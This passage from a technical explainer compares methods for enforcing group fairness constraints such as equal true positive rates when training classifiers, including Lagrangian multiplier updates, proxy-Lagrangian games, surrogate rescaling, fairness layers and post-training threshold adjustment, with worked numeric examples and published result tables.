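3. Train with λ halfway between the two values, and keep the half of the interval in which the sign changes.
4. Repeat step 3, then return whichever of the two remaining classifiers has the smaller absolute hard gap.

Ten halvings narrow the interval to about 0.001, with 12 training runs in all.

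The search works only if the hard gap changes continuously with λ, so that it can't jump from positive to negative without passing through 0. Lohaus and colleagues prove continuity for the whole population when the training objective is strongly convex, which they ensure by adding a squared penalty on the model's weights. Strong convexity with constant m means that moving a distance d from the minimum raises the objective by at least md²/2. Let f and f′ be the classifiers that minimise the objective at λ and λ′, and let R be the fairness penalty. Applying the inequality once at each minimum and adding the results gives

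m × d² ≤ (λ − λ′) × (R(f′) − R(f)).

If R always lies between −B and B, the distance between the two classifiers is at most √(2B|λ − λ′|/m), so a small change in λ changes the classifier only slightly. As long as hardly anyone has a logit of exactly 0, the population's hard gap also changes only slightly.

Neural networks lack this guarantee. In the earlier cosine example, the minimum jumps from π/2 to 0 as the multiplier passes 1. A binary search would converge to 1 and find only those two solutions, missing arcsin(ε), which lies between them. On a finite dataset the hard gap also moves in steps, so the search may skip over 0 even in the convex case. One multiplier cannot generally bring two gaps to 0, so the method covers demographic parity and equality of opportunity but not equalised odds.

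On CelebA, SearchFair worked almost as well with the RBF kernel as with the linear classifier described earlier. The TPR gap fell from 0.16 to 0.02, and the error rate rose from 15% to 16%. But on Adult, every method that achieved demographic parity did so with a nearly constant classifier. A search can therefore close the hard gap and still return a classifier of little use.

### One multiplier update in the running example

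Another way to use the hard gap is to adjust λ during a single training run. In the running example, the soft gap is 0 and the hard gap is −0.5. Take a tolerance of 0.05, a multiplier of 1 and a multiplier step size of 0.5. The update described in the first section gives

λ ← 1 + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.05) = 1.225.

The multiplier grows, as it should. But if the penalty is the absolute soft gap, the larger multiplier does not help. The absolute value has a kink at 0, where common software sets its slope to 0. If another part of the training step moves the soft gap slightly away from 0, the penalty simply pushes it back:

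| Soft gap (A − B) | Effect of the absolute penalty | Direction that would reduce the hard gap |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | raises A's scores, lowers B's | raise A's scores, lower B's |
| 0 | none | raise A's scores, lower B's |
| 0.01 | lowers A's scores, raises B's | raise A's scores, lower B's |

The decisions may stay the same while λ keeps growing. After 100 updates λ would be 23.5, and training would put more and more weight on keeping the soft gap at 0. A squared penalty has the same problem.

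The remedy is to split the absolute constraint into two signed ones, each with its own multiplier:

TPR_A − TPR_B ≤ ε and TPR_B − TPR_A ≤ ε.

The hard gap violates only the second constraint, so it determines which way to correct the scores, which the soft gap of 0 could not do. The constraint's multiplier λ grows, and the model's loss gains the term λ × (soft TPR_B − soft TPR_A). This term is currently 0 but has a nonzero slope, so minimising it changes the scores. Per unit of λ, it pushes the score of each rejected member of group A up with a slope of about 0.047 and the score of each member of group B down with a slope of 0.060. These values are the sigmoid's slopes from the earlier table, divided by the four people in each group.

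Straight-through training also uses the hard gap to set its direction, but only the gap's current value. The multiplier adds up past violations, so the pressure grows until the gap is within the tolerance. This can cause overshooting. Starting from 0, the second multiplier would reach 1.125 after five updates. If all four members of group B then fell below the threshold together, the hard gap would jump to 0.5, but that multiplier would take another five updates to return to 0 and would push in the wrong direction until it did.

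### The proxy-Lagrangian game

Cotter and colleagues turned the signed updates into a method with a guarantee in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*. They treat training as a game between the model's parameters and the multipliers. Equalised odds with two groups has four signed constraints. Let g_k be the amount by which the hard rates exceed the limit in constraint k, and let g̃_k be its soft counterpart. The multipliers λ₁ to λ₄ apply to the constraints and λ₀ applies to the prediction loss. All five are non-negative and sum to 1. The two sides of the game have different objectives:

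- The model's parameters move to lower λ₀ × prediction loss + Σ λ_k g̃_k.
- The multipliers move to raise Σ λ_k g_k.

The model's objective contains only smooth functions, and the multipliers' objective needs only the values of the hard rates. Ordinary Lagrangian training would use the same constraint function in both objectives. Here the soft constraint is a proxy for the hard one, hence the name "proxy-Lagrangian".

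Training saves the model after each step. The final classifier is a random mixture of the saved models, each chosen with probability proportional to the value of λ₀ when it was saved.

The reason for this unusual weighting lies in the rule for updating the multipliers, which has low "swap regret". In hindsight, moving all the weight that the rule gave to one item onto another would have increased the multipliers' average objective by at most a small amount r. The prediction loss contributes nothing to that objective. Moving its weight to constraint k would have added the average of λ₀g_k, so this average is at most r. Dividing by the average of λ₀ gives

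expected hard violation of constraint k in the mixture ≤ r / (average of λ₀).

The bound concerns hard rates, although no gradient of a hard rate appears anywhere in the algorithm.

A mixture can also handle the non-convexity that makes a binary search fail. In the cosine example, choosing x = π/2 with probability ε and x = 0 otherwise gives an average sine of ε and an average cosine of 1 − ε, which is lower than the √(1 − ε²) of the best single solution. At ε = 0.5, the cosine is 0.5 for the mixture and 0.87 for the single solution.

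Once training has finished, a linear program can reduce the mixture from thousands of models to a few. It chooses the probabilities that minimise the average loss while meeting the constraints, and the resulting mixture needs at most one more model than there are constraints exactly at their limit. Equalised odds with two groups constrains two gaps, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates. With a positive tolerance, neither gap can be at its upper and lower limits at once, so three models are enough. People on whom the models agree receive the same decision every time, but the earlier objections to random decisions apply to everyone else. A developer who deploys just one of the saved models loses the guarantee.

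The guarantee has two further weaknesses. First, it requires r to be small and the average of λ₀ not to be small. To ensure the latter, the proof assumes that some model satisfies all the soft constraints with some slack. The proof also requires each soft constraint to be an upper bound on the hard one, which the plain sigmoid is not. The hinge functions are upper bounds, but they are so loose that no classifier can satisfy both directions of a gap constraint when ε is below 1, as an earlier section showed. Second, the theory assumes that model updates come close to minimising the soft objective, which gradient descent on a neural network may not achieve.

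The method can still work well. Lohaus and colleagues, who developed SearchFair, compared the two methods on CelebA. The method reduced the hard TPR gap to 0.02 with a linear classifier and 0.03 with an RBF kernel, with error rates of 17% and 16% respectively, which is almost the same as SearchFair's results. However, Lohaus and colleagues had to choose its number of training passes carefully to get stable results.

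### Rescaling one group's surrogate

The balanced surrogate of Yao and colleagues uses the hard rates to correct the soft gap itself. It multiplies group B's surrogate by a balance factor κ, chosen so that the adjusted soft gap equals the hard gap. Although they developed the method for demographic parity, the same calculation works for TPR:

soft TPR_A − κ × soft TPR_B = hard gap,

which gives

κ = (soft TPR_A − hard gap) / soft TPR_B.

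In the running example, κ = (0.60 + 0.50)/0.60 = 1.83. The adjusted soft gap is then −0.50, so the penalty starts to raise group A's scores and lower group B's. The method trains the classifier with κ fixed, recalculates κ from the new decisions, and repeats until κ changes by no more than 0.01. To prevent oscillation, each new κ is 90% of the calculated value plus 10% of the previous κ.

If the process settles with a penalty of 0, the hard gap on the training data is also 0. This follows from substituting the condition for a zero penalty, soft TPR_A = κ × soft TPR_B, into the formula for κ. With a finite λ, the prediction loss usually keeps the penalty above 0, so some of the gap remains.

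The correction changes the surrogate's slopes as well as its value. Multiplying group B's surrogate by 1.83 raises the slope for the group's members from 0.24 to 0.44, while the slope for the rejected members of group A stays at 0.19. The method therefore strengthens the tendency towards levelling down in this example.

The result can also depend on which group's surrogate receives the factor. Suppose everyone in group A has a predicted probability of 0.51 and everyone in group B has 0.49. The hard gap is 1, and κ = (0.51 − 1)/0.49 = −1. A negative factor would reverse the direction of group B's surrogate, so the algorithm drops the correction by setting κ to 1. Swapping the names of the two groups would make κ 2.92, and the correction could go ahead.

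Yao and colleagues tested the method with five surrogates on three datasets. The table gives the average absolute gap in acceptance rates on test data, before and after balancing.

| Surrogate | Adult | Bank Marketing | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.060 → 0.053 | 0.037 → 0.032 | 0.039 → 0.035 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.052 → 0.041 | 0.043 → 0.040 | 0.039 → 0.036 |
| Hinge | 0.051 → 0.042 | 0.035 → 0.029 | 0.033 → 0.033 |
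| Sigmoid | 0.033 → 0.037 | 0.021 → 0.024 | 0.034 → 0.031 |
| σ(wz) | 0.029 → 0.037 | 0.014 → 0.013 | 0.030 → 0.029 |

Balancing helped the unbounded surrogates in eight of nine cases, but it made the two sigmoids worse as often as it made them better. No change exceeded 0.011, and almost all were smaller than the standard deviations. On Adult, the unbounded surrogates had larger gaps even with balancing than a plain sigmoid had without it.

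### When the training gap is zero

All these methods can fail on new data if they measure the hard gap on the training set. A large neural network can often fit its training data perfectly. It then has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0 in every group, so both hard gaps are 0. The soft gaps are also close to 0 if the predictions are confident. The multipliers shrink to 0 and the fairness term disappears. On test data, the network might still have a TPR of 0.9 in one group and 0.7 in the other.

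Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) examined this problem in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, with experiments on facial recognition and medical diagnosis. They found that large networks overfit the fairness objective, much as they can overfit the labels, so fairness on the training set was poor evidence of fairness on new images.

An obvious response is to measure the hard rates on people the network has not trained on, as *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) does. The method computes the model's gradients on one dataset and updates the multipliers using hard rates from a separate validation set. In the example above, the training gap is 0 but the validation gap is 0.2, so the multiplier increases.

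The validation data influence the model only through the multipliers, and equalised odds with two groups needs only four, so a network with millions of parameters has little opportunity to memorise the validation set. For the same reason, the theoretical bound on constraint violations for new data depends on the complexity of the multipliers, not on that of the model. In experiments, using two datasets also improved how well the constraints held on new data.

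Held-out multipliers reveal the disparity, but the correction still has to pass through the training data. Suppose the network can set the logit of every training example separately, and λ applies to soft TPR_A − soft TPR_B. If the training set has N people, of whom N_A1 are qualified members of group A, each of those members adds

−log(p)/N + λp/N_A1

to the total loss. This is smallest at p = N_A1/(λN), or at p = 1 if that value is above 1. If 30% of the training set are qualified members of group A, their predicted probability is 0.6 at λ = 0.5 and falls below 0.5 once λ passes 0.6. At that point, the group's training TPR drops from 1 to 0 all at once. Real networks can't move each logit separately, so the change would be less abrupt, but the multiplier gives no information about which decisions to change. Regularisation or early stopping, which prevent a perfect fit, leave the surrogate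 with more useful differences between people.

Splitting the data also leaves few people from small groups for measuring error rates. If group B has 20 qualified people and half of them go into the validation set, the standard error of the group's measured TPR rises from 0.102 to 0.145. The developer then needs a third dataset for the final test, because training has already used the validation rates.

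### Penalties with a fixed multiplier

Simpler penalties that never use the hard rates are an alternative to the methods above. The *FAIRRET* library of Buyl and colleagues offers two kinds, both with a fixed λ. The first penalises differences in soft rates directly. The second finds the closest set of predicted probabilities that has equal soft rates and penalises the distance to it. Finding this set requires solving a small optimisation problem at every training step, but ten iterations were enough in their tests.

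The second kind gives different people different gradients. When a group's soft rate is too high, the penalty lowers that group's high probabilities more strongly than its low ones. This addresses the complaint that an ordinary soft penalty pushes everyone in a cell the same way.

Buyl and colleagues trained neural networks on four tabular datasets with ten random seeds. For demographic parity and equality of opportunity, the distance penalty gave better trade-offs than the direct penalty, and both beat three older methods. The comparison was easier for *FAIRRET* because the older methods were designed only to make predictions independent of group, and could handle just one sensitive attribute at a time. The reported violations are computed from predicted probabilities, so they show that the penalties reduce the soft gaps, as designed, but not how far the hard gaps fell.

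### Constraints on group losses

*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) limits the difference between two groups' average cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is smooth, so the constraint needs no surrogate for the decision. Among people with label 1, the difference is the log-sigmoid gap with its sign reversed. It is 0.21 in the running example, so this constraint would detect a disparity that the plain soft gap misses.

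The experiments, however, compared the overall losses of white and non-white people without separating them by label. They used census data on 17,917 Oklahoma residents to predict whether a person's income was above $50,000. The paper also lists a constraint for equalised odds, but this constraint adds the signed loss differences for the two labels, so a disadvantage among qualified people could cancel an advantage among unqualified people.

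Four algorithms imposed the loss constraint. Two were augmented Lagrangian methods, which combine a multiplier with a squared penalty. The other two were Stochastic Ghost, which solves a small constrained problem at each step, and the switching subgradient method, which measures the constraint and then takes a step to reduce the prediction loss if the constraint holds or the violation if it doesn't. The "separation" score in the table is 0 when the groups have equal TPRs and equal FPRs.

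| Method | Separation, training | Separation, test | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 0.124 | 0.155 ± 0.015 | 20.9% |
| *FAIRRET* penalty | 0.128 | 0.141 ± 0.028 | 21.1% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.112 | 0.114 ± 0.014 | 24.4% |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.091 | 0.108 ± 0.018 | 22.3% |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.103 | 0.123 ± 0.059 | 23.9% |
| Switching subgradient | 0.139 | 0.168 ± 0.036 | 21.2% |

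The smoothed augmented Lagrangian method reduced separation by about 30% and lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. The switching method satisfied the loss constraint best, but its separation score was no better than that of training without a fairness term. Equal average losses evidently don't ensure equal error rates. Every method also had a higher separation score on test data than on training data.

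The table is not a fair test of penalties for equalised odds, because the *FAIRRET* penalty targeted differences in accuracy. In a second experiment, on Virginia residents in five marital-status groups, a penalty and a constraint used the same group losses and performed comparably. The constrained methods' main advantage was lower sensitivity to their settings, whereas the penalty's λ had to be tuned in preliminary runs. This agrees with Ramirez and colleagues' argument for constraints over fixed penalties.

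### Exact equality as a constraint

Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, remove the tolerance and require the groups' rates to be equal. The multiplier μ can then be positive or negative, and its update is simply

μ ← μ + η_μ × gap.

This has the same effect as two signed constraints with a tolerance of 0, where μ is the difference between their multipliers. In the running example, the hard gap would make μ negative, which would push group A's scores up. If the update used the plain soft gap instead, μ would stay at 0.

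They trained classifiers on COMPAS under demographic parity, replacing the decision with a steep sigmoid, and averaged the results over ten random splits. The equality constraint produced the smallest disparity between groups, about the same as a tolerance of 0.0001. A tolerance of 0.01 left noticeably more. They conclude that with exact equality, the developer doesn't have to choose a tolerance, which is difficult.

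Exact equality makes less sense for hard rates in small groups. If group A has seven qualified people and group B has five, their TPRs can be equal only at 0 or 1. The paper's theory, which bounds the error from using a finite sample and a limited model, also requires constraint functions with a bounded rate of change. A sigmoid meets this condition but a yes-or-no decision does not, so the theorem covers only soft rates.

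### Fairness layers

Another way to enforce a constraint is to build it into the network. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) adds a final layer that replaces a batch of outputs with the closest batch that satisfies the constraint. Gradients pass through the layer, so the rest of the network can adapt to it during training.

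To equalise two groups' mean logits when group A's mean exceeds group B's by g, the layer subtracts g × N_B/(N_A + N_B) from every logit in group A and adds g × N_A/(N_A + N_B) to every logit in group B. Shifting each group's logits by a constant amounts to giving the groups different thresholds. In the running example, g is 0.52, so group A's logits fall by 0.26 and group B's rise by the same amount. No logit crosses the threshold, so the hard gap stays at −0.5.

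The guarantee therefore applies to average outputs, not decisions. For equalised odds, the layer would also need each person's true label to calculate the averages, and a lender has the labels during training but not when a new applicant arrives. The output for one person also depends on who else is in the batch. For small batches, Troxell and colleagues offer an algorithm that lets individual batches violate the constraint while controlling the average violation over time.

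They tested the layer on smile detection in CelebA and on age classification in FairFace, another collection of face photographs, with five network architectures. The constraints concerned average logits across demographic groups. The layer gave the highest accuracy in all ten cases. Networks trained without the layer, whose outputs were then adjusted in the same way, were 0.3 to 4.3 percentage points less accurate. On CelebA, the best architecture was 91.8% accurate with the layer and 88.8% accurate with the later adjustment.

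The penalty baselines were only about 50% accurate on CelebA and 55% on FairFace. Troxell and colleagues chose the penalty weights to satisfy a very strict tolerance first and considered accuracy second, so these networks barely worked as classifiers. The results are weak evidence about how a penalty with a moderate weight would perform at a tolerance of 0.02 or 0.05.

### Comparison with threshold adjustment

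The strongest challenge to all these training methods comes from Cruz and Hardt, who compared them with group-specific thresholds chosen after training. They evaluated thousands of classifiers on several tabular datasets under equalised odds. At its best, threshold adjustment matched or beat the trade-offs between accuracy and fairness of every other method they could evaluate.

Cruz and Hardt attribute many earlier claims of improvement to two errors. The first is comparing methods built on different models. If a fairness method uses gradient boosting and the baseline adjusts the thresholds of a logistic regression, the fairness method may win only because gradient boosting is more accurate. The second is comparing classifiers with different remaining gaps, since a classifier that tolerates a larger gap can usually be more accurate. They remove both differences with a step they call unprocessing,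 in which they take a classifier trained for fairness and choose the group thresholds that maximise its accuracy, ignoring fairness. This estimates how good the underlying scores are and lets them compare methods from the same starting point and at the same gap.

The result has a theoretical explanation. Suppose a score equals the true probability η that a person has label 1, given their features and group. Accepting that person adds an amount proportional to η to the group's expected TPR and an amount proportional to 1 − η to its expected FPR. The effect on accuracy also depends only on η. Once the decision maker knows η and the group, the remaining features affect none of these quantities, so group-specific thresholds on η, with some randomness at the boundary, can achieve the best possible trade-off. On tabular data, a good model may estimate η well enough to come close.

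The argument fails if the decision maker can't use group membership. The effect of accepting someone then depends on both η and the probability that a person with those features belongs to each group. A single score doesn't contain both, so thresholding it can't recover the best rule in general. A model trained with a fairness term can use the features to make up for the missing group label.

It also fails if the score is a poor estimate of η. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) proved in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* that correcting a classifier after training can be highly suboptimal. In Troxell and colleagues' image experiments, adjusting the outputs after training was also less accurate than training with the adjustment in place. But they equalised average logits, so their results don't contradict Cruz and Hardt's finding about error rates on tabular data.
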